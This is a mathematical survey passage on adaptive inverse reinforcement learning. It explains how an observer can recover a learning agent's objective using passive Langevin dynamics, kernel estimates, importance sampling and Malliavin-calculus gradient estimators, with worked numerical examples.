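Statisticians had worked on a similar problem for decades. Révész (1977), Härdle and Nixdorf (1987), Nazin, Polyak and Tsybakov (1989), and Yin and Yin (1996) studied passive stochastic approximation, in which noisy measurements arrive at points that the algorithm did not choose. One early use was to estimate a regression curve while the data were still coming in. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, give the basic rule, which for an agent that maximises J reads

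αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + ε K_Δ(θₖ − αₖ) gₖ.

Here α is a point that the observer moves through parameter space, ε is the observer's own step size, and K_Δ is a kernel with bandwidth Δ. With the common Gaussian kernel, a gradient one bandwidth away from α gets 61% of the weight of a gradient at α, and one three bandwidths away gets about 1%.

Under this rule, α climbs until the gradient is zero, usually at a local maximum of J. The observer then learns where one peak of the agent's objective is and very little about the rest. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) changes the rule so that it recovers the whole function.

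Their method builds on Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + ε(β/2)∇J(αₖ) + √ε wₖ,

where wₖ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise and β is a positive constant. The gradient pushes α uphill and the noise scatters it, so α keeps wandering instead of settling on a peak. If the steps are small, the share of time that α spends near each point approaches a density h at which the push and the scattering balance:

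(β/2) h∇J = ½∇h.

Dividing both sides by h/2 gives ∇log h = β∇J, so log h equals βJ plus a constant. This makes h the Gibbs distribution, proportional to exp(βJ). The observer can therefore read J from a histogram of the points that α visits. If α appears 7.4 times as often near one parameter setting as near another, βJ is higher there by log 7.4, or about 2.

If there were only one parameter, the observer could turn slopes into heights by adding up the slopes from left to right. With N parameters it would need a grid, and Krishnamurthy and Yin put the number of grid points at the order of 2^N, which is about a million for 20 parameters. A wandering point needs no grid, although it has its own difficulties when N is large.

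### Why a kernel alone gives the wrong distribution

Ordinary Langevin dynamics requires the gradient at α, which a passive observer doesn't have. The obvious remedy is to replace ∇J(αₖ) with K_Δ(θₖ − αₖ)gₖ, using the kernel from passive stochastic approximation. To analyse this substitution, Krishnamurthy and Yin assume that the agent's learning consists of many runs, each starting at an independent random point with density ρ. The runs may come from one agent that restarts whenever it gets stuck, as is common when J has several peaks, or from different agents with the same objective, such as colleagues who each begin with their own driving habits. Without restarts, a single run would soon settle near one point and supply no gradients from anywhere else.

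If ε is small, α hardly moves while the agent supplies a great many gradients, so their combined effect is close to their average effect. Averaging over the noise turns gₖ into ∇J(θₖ). Averaging over the restarts then turns θₖ into a draw from ρ. The average push on α is therefore

(β/2) ∫ K_Δ(θ − α) ∇J(θ) ρ(θ) dθ.

As the bandwidth shrinks, the kernel concentrates its weight at θ = α, and the integral approaches ρ(α)∇J(α). For smooth functions, the error is of order Δ².

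The factor ρ(α) measures how often the agent supplies gradients near α. It is harmless in passive stochastic approximation, because ρ∇J is zero exactly where ∇J is zero, so the peaks do not move. The Langevin method, however, depends on the size of ρ∇J everywhere. Balancing this term against the noise gives ∇log h = βρ∇J, so the slopes of J get less weight where the agent rarely starts.

For example, let β = 1 and suppose J has one parameter and two peaks with a valley between them. The agent starts on the left slope more often than on the right.

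| | Left peak | Right peak |
|---|---|---|
| True height above the valley | 2 | 3 |
| Density of starting points on the slope | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Height recovered with the kernel alone | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The observer would conclude that the left peak is the better policy, and more data would only make it more confident. With several parameters, the result is even harder to interpret because ρ∇J is usually not the gradient of any function.

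### Correcting for where the agent starts

If the observer knows ρ, it can divide each weighted gradient by ρ(α). The two factors then cancel, the limit is ordinary Langevin dynamics, and the heights in the example come out as 2 and 3. But where ρ is small, dividing by it turns the few gradients that arrive into very large steps. In their main algorithm, Krishnamurthy and Yin slow the observer down instead:

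αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + ε[K_Δ(θₖ − αₖ)(β/2)gₖ + ∇ρ(αₖ)]ρ(αₖ) + √ε ρ(αₖ)wₖ.

Now ρ(α) multiplies both the gradient and the noise, so α moves slowly where information is scarce. When the size of the noise varies from place to place, the push times h has to equal ½∇(ρ²h). After averaging and shrinking the bandwidth, the push is (β/2)ρ²∇J + ρ∇ρ, which gives

(β/2)ρ²h∇J + ρh∇ρ = ½∇(ρ²h) = ρh∇ρ + ½ρ²∇h.

The terms containing ∇ρ cancel, which is why the rule includes ∇ρ. Dividing what is left by ½ρ²h gives ∇log h = β∇J again, so the long-run distribution is correct wherever ρ is positive. Convergence can be slow, however. Where ρ is 0.01, the noise is a hundredth of its size where ρ is 1, so α needs about 10,000 times as many steps to move the same distance.

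The observer does not need to know the agent's step size η. It divides each change in θ by its own step size ε, which gives βgₖ, where β = η/ε. Since β is unknown, the observer recovers J only up to scale and a constant. The 2021 paper gives the change in θ the wrong sign here, which Krishnamurthy corrects in the later monograph. The observer keeps ε fixed, so old gradients gradually lose their influence and it can track a changing objective. If J jumps at random times, on about the same timescale as α moves, the limit is a Langevin process that switches from one objective to the next.

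The averaging argument assumes that the points where the agent supplies gradients have the same density, ρ, as its starting points. This is nearly true when runs are short and the agent's steps are tiny, because the agent hardly leaves its starting point. An agent that makes real progress in each run spends more time near the peaks than ρ implies. If the observed points have density q instead, both corrections leave a factor of q/ρ in front of the gradient, and a milder version of the original error returns.

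### Agents with many parameters

With many parameters, almost every point the agent visits is far from α, so the kernel gives almost every gradient a weight close to zero. The convergence proof also assumes that ε shrinks faster than Δ^N, where Δ is the bandwidth and N is the number of parameters. For 10 parameters and a bandwidth of 0.1, Δ^N is one ten-billionth.

Krishnamurthy and Yin therefore propose a multi-kernel version, in which the observer collects a pool of L gradients before each move and uses their weighted average:

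αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + ε(β/2) [Σ K_Δ(θᵢ − αₖ)gᵢ / Σ K_Δ(θᵢ − αₖ)] + √ε wₖ, summing over the pool.

In a large pool with a small bandwidth, the upper sum divided by L is close to ρ(α)∇J(α), and the lower sum divided by L is close to ρ(α). Their ratio is therefore close to ∇J(α), so the observer doesn't need to know ρ. The division also corrects for where the observed points lie, which removes the factor q/ρ, and averaging over the pool makes the gradient less noisy. They used pools of 100 for a classifier with 124 parameters, where they expected the single-kernel version to take far too long.

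The weights always sum to one, so α moves at full speed even when every point in the pool is far away, following distant gradients that may be quite wrong. The next section addresses this problem. Another standard remedy in high dimensions is to combine coordinates of the most promising old points into new ones. A passive observer can't use this remedy because they have no gradient at the new points and cannot ask for one.

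### How long the observer has to watch

The 2021 proof shows that α approaches the right distribution as ε goes to zero, but not how quickly. Snow and Krishnamurthy bound the error of the single-kernel algorithm after k steps. They use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which one would have to move points to turn the distribution of αₖ into the Gibbs distribution. Up to constants, their bound is

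kε√ε + exp(−kε).

The first term is the error from moving in separate steps rather than continuously, and it builds up over time. The second is the remaining influence of α's starting point, and it fades. The observer has to make kε large enough for that influence to become small, then make ε small enough to keep the first term small.

Suppose each term should be 0.05, and ignore the constants. Then kε must be log 20, or about 3.0. The first term is 3.0√ε, which equals 0.05 when ε is about 0.00028, and so k is about 10,800 steps. Making each term 0.025 takes about 80,000 steps. (A later remark in the paper has k√ε as the first term. That term could not be small at these step sizes, and it doesn't match the step sizes in the theorem.)

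The bound concerns the distribution of α after k steps, so 10,800 steps yield only one usable point. To estimate the density, Snow and Krishnamurthy run the algorithm repeatedly on fresh data from the agent and keep the last point of each run. To collect 1,000 points, the observer would have to watch at least 10.8 million of the agent's steps. They then smooth the points into a density with a second kernel and take its logarithm. They do this only within a bounded region, because the logarithm is very sensitive to errors where the density is close to zero. A second theorem shows that enough runs can make the average error in J over that region as small as desired.

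The constants may matter more than the step counts. In the proof they grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and the proof does not cover the multi-kernel version. The theorem also requires the agent's restarts to be very close together, with a spread that shrinks with a scale factor between ε² and ε^1.5. For ε = 0.00028, that factor is between about 0.00000008 and 0.000005. Snow and Krishnamurthy explain that this requirement comes from the way they proved the theorem, but a passive observer still cannot make the theorem apply, because it can choose its step size and bandwidth but not where the agent restarts. The bound is more useful as a guide to how the errors trade off than as a guarantee about a particular agent.

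### What the observer has to know about the agent

All versions of the method assume that the agent takes gradient steps. Many learning programs instead use optimisers such as Adam, which rescales each step by the typical size of recent gradients. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest that their analysis could extend to Adam, but the observer would first have to undo the rescaling to recover the gradients.

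The objective must also fall off for extreme parameters, or exp(βJ) is not a proper distribution. The commuter's objective instead levels off at −23.5 on one side and −30 on the other, so α would drift without limit. Programmers often solve this by adding a penalty for large parameters, but the observer then recovers the total reward minus the penalty. Krishnamurthy and Yin avoid this in one example by describing the action probabilities with angles, which cover every policy within a bounded range.

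The most demanding assumption is that the observer can see the parameters. In practice, the observer would have to estimate a commuter's θ from the share of mornings on the motorway, and dividing the change in θ by a small step size magnifies the estimation error. Suppose the commuter keeps each value of θ for 100 mornings before taking the next step. Near θ = 0, each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.28. Dividing by η = 0.1 gives a standard error of 2.8 in a slope of 1.625.

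An observer can do much better if it assumes a form for the reward, because every step then provides evidence about the same few unknowns. In 2019 Jacq and colleagues introduced the problem of "learning from a learner" and solved it for agents whose every new policy is an improvement of a particular soft-optimal kind. Real learners sometimes get worse before they get better. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume only that the agent takes gradient steps and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let ω be the vector of unknown weights and ψ(θ) the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy with parameters θ. Then J(θ) = ω·ψ(θ), and every step satisfies

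θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = ηₜ Ψₜ ω,

where Ψₜ is the matrix of derivatives of ψ at θₜ. This is linear in ω, so the observer can find the weights by least squares. The solution is unique if the matrices for all the steps, stacked together, have full column rank.

For the commuter, the only feature is discounted minutes. At θ = 0, the expected total of discounted minutes changes by −1.625 per unit of θ, and the commuter changes θ by 0.1625. The equation 0.1625 = 0.1 × (−1.625) × ω gives ω = −1, the correct reward per minute, from a single exact step. The method needs no restarts or kernel because the features relate the gradient at one point to the gradients everywhere else.

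In practice the observer has to estimate Ψₜ from trajectories. Ramponi and colleagues' bound on the error in the weights falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories from each policy. Watching more learning steps reduces only part of the error. The rest is a bias from errors in Ψₜ, which only better estimates of Ψₜ can remove. They also give a version of the method for an observer who sees only trajectories. It first fits a policy to the trajectories from each stage of learning, then alternates between estimating the step sizes and the weights until both converge. Only the product of step size and weights affects the agent's updates, so the scale of the reward remains unknown.

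Choosing good features is hard, so Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, replace them with a neural network that assigns a reward to each state the agent enters. Their observer sees only states and actions but knows the agent's learning rate. Because the agent keeps changing its policy, each policy produces very few examples, so they group consecutive trajectories into bundles and fit one policy to each bundle. Larger bundles reduce noise but mix policies that differ more. They treat the changes in the fitted parameters from one bundle to the next as the agent's gradient steps. However, different weights in a neural network can produce the same policy, so a change in the fitted weights need not match any change in the agent. To limit this, they use only the last layer of the network.

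They also bound the expected squared error of the fitted policy. If consecutive policies differ by at most c in total variation distance, the first term of the bound for a bundle of B trajectories is 4γ(B − 1)c/(1 − γ). Their tests use γ = 0.999 and B = 15, which makes this term about 56,000c. Because the squared error cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if c is below about 0.00002. The theorem therefore gives little support for bundles of that size, and the evidence for them comes from simulations.

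### Why total reward does not determine reward

The Langevin method recovers J(θ), the total reward that each policy earns. An observer who knows J can compare any two policies the agent might adopt in its present environment without knowing the transition probabilities. Predictions for a different environment require the reward function r(s,a), which J does not determine.

To see this, take any function Φ of the state and add potential shaping to the reward:

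r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

For an agent that follows the policy with parameters θ, the expected total of the added terms over the first T steps is the expected value of

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)].

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). With finitely many states, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. Therefore

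J′(θ) = J(θ) − E[Φ(s₀)].

The agent's parameters don't affect where it starts, so E[Φ(s₀)] is the same for every policy. Subtracting a constant from J doesn't change its gradients. It doesn't change the Gibbs distribution either, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalised. An observer who knew J perfectly, up to that constant, could still choose any value of Φ for each state.

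J determines everything else about the reward if the parameters can represent every policy and the agent can reach every state. J is a sum of the rewards r(s,a), each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. With n states and k actions, there are nk of these visit counts. They must satisfy one equation per state, because the agent leaves each state as often as it enters it, allowing for discounting and the starting state. The counts can therefore vary in nk − n independent directions, so J fixes nk − n combinations of the rewards and leaves n unknown.

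Cao and colleagues found the same ambiguity for a soft-optimal expert. Observing an agent's entire learning process reveals far more about its reward than observing the final policy of a perfectly rational agent, which yields only inequalities. But it narrows the reward down no further than observing a soft-optimal expert whose λ is known, and it may also leave the reward's scale unknown.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent starts in A. With the flat reward, it receives −0.693 at every step, so every policy earns −0.693/(1 − 0.9) = −6.93. With the deposit reward, an agent that always switches receives −9.693, then 9.307, then −9.693 again, and its discounted total is also −6.93, as is that of every other policy. J is flat in both cases, so neither agent has a gradient to follow. If someone now blocks the way out of A, an agent that keeps choosing switch still earns −6.93 with the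 flat reward but −96.93 with the deposit reward. An observer could not have predicted this difference from watching the agents learn beforehand, however long it watched.

The least-squares method of Ramponi and colleagues returns a single set of weights because its rank condition rules out this ambiguity. If some combination of the features amounted to potential shaping, its total would be the same for every policy, so the derivative of that total would be zero and the stacked matrix would not have full rank. Using a separate feature for each state-action pair, for instance, always violates the condition. The weights are therefore unique only when no combination of the chosen features amounts to shaping, and observing the agent learn does not reveal whether those features were the right choice.

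The argument concerns the average gradient, and a single noisy step can contain more information. Sivakumar and colleagues' rule multiplies each step by the reward just received and leaves out later rewards, so an agent using it does not climb J, and potential shaping would change how it moves. The usual form of the REINFORCE algorithm does climb J on average, but even there the agent multiplies a direction that depends on its trajectory by the total reward from that trajectory. An observer who can work out the direction can divide it out to get the total. If moves are deterministic, shaping changes the total of a long run by −Φ(s₀), so runs from different starting states would reveal Φ in those states. The observer would need to know the agent's exact parameters, its learning rate, its update rule and the trajectory behind each step.

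## Why rare events spoil gradient estimates

The passive Langevin algorithm needs the gradient of the agent's objective at α, a point that the observer chooses and the agent has probably never visited. Krishnamurthy and Snow (2026), in *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this counterfactual gradient as an average over the agent's runs:

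∇L(α) = E[∇L(X_s) | X_s = α].

L is the agent's loss, the negative of J, and X_s is the agent's parameter setting at a time s after a restart, which the observer may choose.

The equation is true by definition, because a run that is at α has the gradient ∇L(α). It is useful because it turns the gradient at a chosen place into a conditional average, which observers can often estimate from data they did not control. For example, an observer can estimate the commuter's average journey on days with a jam by averaging over those days. The bridge jams one morning in four, so 1,000 mornings supply about 250 examples.

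This recipe fails for the condition X_s = α. The agent's noise spreads X_s over a continuous range, so any exact value has probability zero and the observer has no runs to average. Krishnamurthy and Snow also write the conditional average as a ratio,

E[∇L(X_s) δ(X_s − α)] / E[δ(X_s − α)],

where the Dirac delta δ is zero everywhere except at a single point. In a finite set of runs, the top and bottom of this ratio will both be zero.

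### Using "near" in place of "at"

The usual fix is to replace δ with a kernel, so that runs near α count too. The ratio then becomes the same kind of weighted average as in the multi-kernel algorithm. The simplest kernel gives equal weight to every run within a distance Δ of α and zero weight to the rest, so the estimate is the average gradient over the runs in that window.

Suppose the observer is estimating the slope of the new commuter's objective at θ = 0, which is 1.625. It has 1,000 slope measurements, taken at points drawn from a standard normal distribution, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The slope is highest at 0, so including points farther from 0 makes the average too low.

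| Bandwidth Δ | Slopes in the window | Standard error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.11 | −0.001 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 383 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 683 | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.11 |

A narrow window leaves too few slopes to average out the noise, and a wide one includes too many slopes from the wrong place.

The same trade-off exists with any number of parameters d. Over a short distance, the gradient changes almost in a straight line, and errors from opposite sides of α mostly cancel. What remains is proportional to Δ². This includes the error that arises when the agent visits one side of α more than the other. The volume of the window is proportional to Δ^d, so it contains a number of runs proportional to nΔ^d, and the variance is inversely proportional to that number. For some constants a and b, the mean squared error is therefore about

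aΔ⁴ + b/(nΔ^d).

Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives the best bandwidth, which is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)). The typical error is then proportional to n^(−2/(d+4)), so halving it takes 2^((d+4)/2) times as much data.

| Method | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average, any number of parameters | 4 times |
| Kernel, 1 parameter | 5.7 times |
| Kernel, 4 parameters | 16 times |
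| Kernel, 10 parameters | 128 times |
| Kernel, 124 parameters | 18 billion billion times |

This calculation treats α as fixed, but the Langevin algorithm updates α using the biased estimates. Snow and Krishnamurthy note that the bias then depends in a complex way on the algorithm, the agent's path and the objective together.

### How empty ten dimensions are

The number of samples needed rises so fast because, with many parameters, almost none fall close to any given point. In one dimension, about 8% of samples from a standard normal distribution fall within 0.1 of the centre, and 38% fall within 0.5. In ten dimensions, only about one sample in 4.4 million falls within 0.5. To include 8% of samples, the observer would have to accept every point within 2.1 of the centre, and the gradient at the farther points may be quite different.

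The centre is also the easiest place to estimate because the density is highest there. Even in one dimension, only about one sample in 1,100 falls within 0.1 of the point 3.

A pool of gradients, like the one in the multi-kernel algorithm, doesn't solve this problem. In ten dimensions, the nearest of 100 points is typically about 1.5 from the centre and the next about 1.7. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2 gives the nearest almost 3,000 times as much weight as the next, so the average is essentially one noisy gradient from the wrong place. A wider bandwidth would reduce the noise but include gradients from further away. Krishnamurthy and Yin used pools of 100 with 124 parameters, which can give accurate gradients only if the gradient changes little, or in a very simple way, over such distances.

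They also describe an observer who can ask for a gradient at α but receives one from a point slightly off α. Every gradient is useful to this observer, so they treat its performance as an upper bound on the passive observer's.

A better way of weighting the points would not remove the dependence on dimension. *Estimating the Minimizer and the Minimum Value of a Regression Function* (Akhavan, Gogolashvili and Tsybakov, 2022) studies an observer who sees noisy values of a function at n random points in d dimensions and wants to estimate the function's minimum value. No method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−β/(2β+d)), where β measures how smooth the function is (roughly, how many bounded derivatives it has). For β = 2 and d = 10 this is n^(−1/7), the same rate as the kernel's. An observer who can choose the points achieves n^(−1/2) for any d.

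Their theorem concerns function values, but a similar limit applies to gradients. Suppose two objectives differ only by a small bump near α. Few observations fall on the bump, so the observations from the two objectives look almost the same even though the gradients at α differ.

In theory, assuming that the gradient is smoother improves the rate of convergence. With β = 10 and ten parameters, halving the error takes only 8 times the data. But to get this rate with Akhavan and colleagues' approach, the observer would have to fit a ninth-degree polynomial in ten variables around α, which has 92,378 coefficients. The lower bound assumes that the observer knows nothing about the gradient except its smoothness. The next section describes a method that uses knowledge of how the agent moves.

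### The same difficulty with a finished expert

Rare events also cause trouble for an observer who watches a finished expert and fits a reward to whole trajectories. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert is exponentially more likely to follow trajectories with higher total reward. Let R(τ) be the total reward of trajectory τ under the observer's current guess, which depends on adjustable weights ω. When moves are deterministic, their model is

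P(τ) = exp(R(τ))/Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(τ)), summing over every possible trajectory.

The observer adjusts ω to make the expert's trajectories as probable as possible. The log-probability of one trajectory is R(τ) − log Z, and differentiating log Z gives the average of ∇R under the model, where ∇ now means the derivative with respect to ω. The gradient is therefore

(average of ∇R over the expert's trajectories) − (average of ∇R over the model's trajectories).

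If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. For example, if the expert makes two left turns per trip and the model makes five, the gradient for the weight on left turns is −3, and the observer lowers that weight. Fitting stops when the counts match.

The expert's average can be calculated directly from the record, but the model's average requires a sum over all trajectories. A driver who chooses between two exits at each of 50 junctions has about 10¹⁵ possible routes. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards to avoid listing them all. The sum over all routes from a junction is a sum over its exits, where each exit contributes exp(reward) times the sum from the next junction. The sum from each junction is calculated once and reused for every route that reaches it. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to Pittsburgh's road network,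 which has over 300,000 road segments, although they considered only reasonably good routes to save time.

Computing Z exactly requires known transition probabilities and a list of states. A robot arm has continuous joint angles, so its states can't all be listed, and perhaps nobody knows exactly how it will move when it touches a plate. The observer then has to estimate Z from a sample.

### Importance sampling

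Importance sampling draws M trajectories from some convenient distribution q and corrects for the choice by dividing by q:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ), summing over the sampled trajectories.

The same weights, exp(R)/q, give the model's average of ∇R. The estimate of Z is unbiased for any q that can produce every trajectory, but nearly every individual estimate can still be inaccurate.

Suppose one trajectory accounts for half of Z, and q produces it once in 10,000 samples. A set of 1,000 samples misses it 90% of the time, and the estimate is about half the true value. If the trajectory appears once, it adds 5Z, and the estimate is about 5.5Z. The trajectory should have half the weight in the model's average of ∇R, but it gets either none or about 91%. When it is missing from the samples, the gradient has no term that lowers its reward, so the observer may keep raising the reward of a trajectory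 that the expert never follows.

The sample also doesn't show that a trajectory is missing. The remaining weights may all be similar, so their variance is small and the estimate looks reliable. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn against using this variance to decide when to stop sampling. They prove that importance sampling needs roughly exp(D) samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from P, which is the average of log(P/q) over trajectories from P.

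For example, suppose the model turns left with probability 0.9 at every junction, while q chooses left and right equally often. Each junction adds 0.37 to D, so the observer needs about 1,600 samples with 20 junctions and about 100 million with 50. These figures are only orders of magnitude, since the theorem's margin for 50 junctions is perhaps a factor of 100 either way. The rule also requires log(P/q) to stay close to its average. It doesn't in the example with one dominant trajectory, where the rule would give 50 samples but the observer needs tens of thousands.

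The best choice is q = P, because every weight then equals Z and a single sample is enough. But the observer would already need to know Z to calculate P, and P changes whenever the reward does. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, improve q and the reward together. A robot runs its current policy, the observer updates the reward using all the trajectories so far, and reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards trajectories with higher values under the new reward. An entropy bonus keeps the policy varied. If the policy converges to the optimum, it produces trajectories with distribution P.

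In simulations, earlier methods with a fixed q generally did not improve when Finn and colleagues gave them more samples. The researchers also had people guide a real robot arm through two tasks, 25 to 30 times each. The arm placed a dish in a rack every time with guided cost learning, and never with a fixed-q method that used about the same number of samples. When the task was pouring almonds into a cup, guided cost learning succeeded 84.7% of the time and the fixed-q method 10%. Those figures measure the policy that the robot learned alongside the reward. When the researchers trained a new pouring policy from the finished reward alone, it succeeded only 34% of the time. They concluded that the learned rewards tended to explain the demonstrations only locally.

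### Better samplers, and who can use them

A policy that concentrates on one good way to do a task may miss another that contributes just as much to Z. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) reduces this risk by making the expert's demonstrations half of the sample. If the current reward is correct, the demonstrations come from P and the mixture is ½P + ½q. No weight can then exceed 2Z, and the relative standard error of an estimate from M trajectories is at most 1/√M, or 10% when M is 100. This bound is not guaranteed while the reward is wrong, because the model may assign high probability to trajectories that appear neither in the demonstrations nor in the policy's runs.

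They also show that the observer can get the same gradient by training a classifier to tell demonstrations from the policy's trajectories, if the classifier has the form P/(P + q) and learns Z as an extra parameter. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, described earlier, uses a similar classifier. This changes how the gradient is calculated, but the classifier still learns only from trajectories that the demonstrator or the policy has produced.

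Importance sampling can handle extremely rare events when someone controls the simulation. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻²⁰³ from 100,000 simulated trajectories. They first computed the most likely way for the event to happen, then drew noise that steered the trajectories towards it and reweighted the results. In the standard version of this method, the relative error grows as the system's own noise gets weaker and the event rarer. They removed that growth by correcting for the shape of the boundary around the event. But a badly chosen sampling distribution q can do worse than direct sampling.

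An observer of an expert that has finished learning can often use such methods without questioning or disturbing the expert. The trajectories the observer needs follow its own guess at the reward, so it can generate them with its own robot or simulator. An observer of an agent that is still learning can reweight the points the agent supplies but cannot draw better ones. To steer the agent's path towards α in a simulation, the observer would need to know how the agent moves there, which depends on the gradient the observer is trying to estimate.

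### Which gaps more data can fill

Whether a longer record would help depends on why the observer has no examples. A rare event, like the reliable commuter's trips in the lane, has a small but positive probability p, so more data always helps. Krishnamurthy and Snow (2026) point out in *Efficient Counterfactual Estimation of Conditional Greeks via Malliavin-based Weak Derivatives* that the amount of direct sampling needed is inversely proportional to p.

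An exact parameter value such as θ = 1 has probability zero, so the record will never contain it. But if the agent keeps landing on both sides of that value, the record will contain points ever closer to it. The observer can then narrow the window as the record grows, so more data still reduces the error, but only at the slow kernel rate. Ordinary importance sampling does not solve this problem because its weights are ratios of probabilities, and Krishnamurthy and Snow note that such a ratio has no meaning when the condition has probability zero.

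More data does not help if the agent never comes near α. The new commuter, for example, starts at θ = 0 and moves away from θ = −2, so a longer record only adds gradients where the observer already has plenty. Akhavan and colleagues exclude this case from their rates by assuming that the density of the data stays above a positive constant throughout the region of interest. The observer needs either a different starting point, which it cannot arrange, or an assumption that links the gradient at θ = −2 to the gradients it has seen, such as a known set of reward features.

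In Krishnamurthy and Snow's model, the agent adds random noise to its steps and restarts at random points, so it has a positive probability of landing in every region. But that probability may be far too small to matter. For example, a normal variable has less than a 1 in 10²³ chance of landing more than ten standard deviations above its mean. If every run misses a window around α, an observer can conclude only that the agent rarely lands there, not whether it ever would, just as with an action that never appears in the record.

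## Replacing the rare condition by an ordinary average

A kernel estimates the gradient at α from the runs that end near α, and there may be very few of them. Krishnamurthy and Snow instead use every run that ends above α, however far above. The idea is easiest to see with a single number Z drawn from a standard normal distribution. The height of its bell curve at α is

φ(α) = E[1{Z > α} Z],

where 1{Z > α} is 1 if Z exceeds α and 0 otherwise. This holds because the bell curve has slope −zφ(z), so adding up zφ(z) from α to infinity gives φ(α). To estimate the height at 1, an observer can take many draws, replace those below 1 with zero, and average the result. The average approaches 0.242, the correct height, and no draw has to land close to 1.

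The same approach works for the average of a function G at α. Integration by parts gives

E[G(Z) δ(Z − α)] = E[1{Z > α}(Z G(Z) − G′(Z))].

The spike δ on the left is the derivative of the step 1{Z > α} on the right. Integration by parts moves that derivative from the step to the rest of the integrand, which produces the factor Z and the term G′. Dividing the second formula by the first gives G(α) as a ratio of two ordinary averages.

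The factor Z is right for a single normal draw. But a learning agent's position depends on the noise at every moment of its run, so the observer needs a version of integration by parts that applies to whole paths.

### Nudging a noisy path

Brownian motion W is the running total of tiny independent normal shocks, with variance 1 per unit of time. The Malliavin derivative D_tF measures how much an outcome F changes, per unit of nudge, when the shock at time t is nudged slightly. For F = W₁, the position at time 1, a nudge at any earlier time moves F by the size of the nudge, so D_tF = 1 for t ≤ 1. For F = W₁², it is 2W₁ by the chain rule. For the average position between times 0 and 1, it is 1 − t, because a nudge at time t moves only the part of the path after t.

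The Skorohod integral S(u) does the job that Z did in the first example. For a weight u_t at each time t, it is the random number that satisfies

E[F S(u)] = E[∫ D_tF u_t dt]

for every suitable outcome F. If u_t depends only on what has happened by time t, S(u) is the Itô integral, which multiplies each shock by its weight and adds up the results. With u_t = 1 up to time 1, S(u) is W₁.

Weights that depend on later events need a correction. Suppose every weight equals W₁, which nobody knows until the end. Multiplying and adding would give W₁ × W₁, which averages 1, but a Skorohod integral must average zero (set F = 1 above). The rule for a weight that is a random number Γ times an ordinary weight v_t is

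S(Γv) = Γ S(v) − ∫ D_tΓ v_t dt,

and here it gives W₁² − 1.

Now let X be the agent's position at a chosen time and G any quantity from the same run. Choose weights for which ∫ D_tX u_t dt = 1 in every run. A tiny nudge changes the step 1{X > α} only if X is exactly at α, so the step's derivative is δ(X − α)D_tX. By the product rule,

∫ D_t(1{X > α}G) u_t dt = δ(X − α)G + 1{X > α} ∫ D_tG u_t dt.

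The average of the left side is E[1{X > α}G S(u)], by the definition of S(u). Rearranging gives

E[G δ(X − α)] = E[1{X > α}(G S(u) − ∫ D_tG u_t dt)].

With G = 1 this becomes E[δ(X − α)] = E[1{X > α}S(u)], the density of X at α. Dividing the previous expression by this density gives the average of G given X = α. The step function 1{X > α} has no Malliavin derivative, so a full proof has to be less direct.

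Paul Malliavin developed this calculus in the 1970s to prove a theorem about random differential equations, and mathematicians in finance later found a practical use for it. *Applications of Malliavin calculus to Monte Carlo methods in finance* (Fournié, Lasry and Lebuchoux) used it to compute how the price of an option responds to the inputs of a pricing model. The method was especially efficient for payoffs that jump, such as a fixed sum paid only if a share ends above a certain price. The sequel, *Applications of Malliavin calculus to Monte-Carlo methods in finance. II* (Fournié, Lasry and colleagues, 2001), extended the method to conditional averages and pointed out that a single set of trajectories from one starting point is enough to compute the answer everywhere. This suits a passive observer, who has one set of trajectories and needs answers for many values of α.

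### The formulas for a learning agent

Krishnamurthy and Snow's agent has one parameter X and takes small gradient steps with added noise, which in the limit gives

dX = −L′(X)dt + √2 dW.

A nudge to the noise at time t moves the agent by √2 times the nudge. After that, the gap between the nudged run and the original shrinks where the loss curves upwards and widens where it curves downwards. At time s, therefore,

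D_tX_s = √2 exp(−∫ L″(X_r)dr), integrating from t to s,

and nudges after s have no effect. The simplest weight is the reciprocal of this sensitivity, divided by s so that the total is 1:

u_t = (1/(√2 s)) exp(∫ L″(X_r)dr), integrating from t to s, for t ≤ s.

The quantity of interest is G = L′(X_s), whose Malliavin derivative is L″(X_s)D_tX_s. With these weights the correction term is simply L″(X_s), so

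L′(α) = E[1{X_s > α}(L′(X_s)S(u) − L″(X_s))] / E[1{X_s > α}S(u)].

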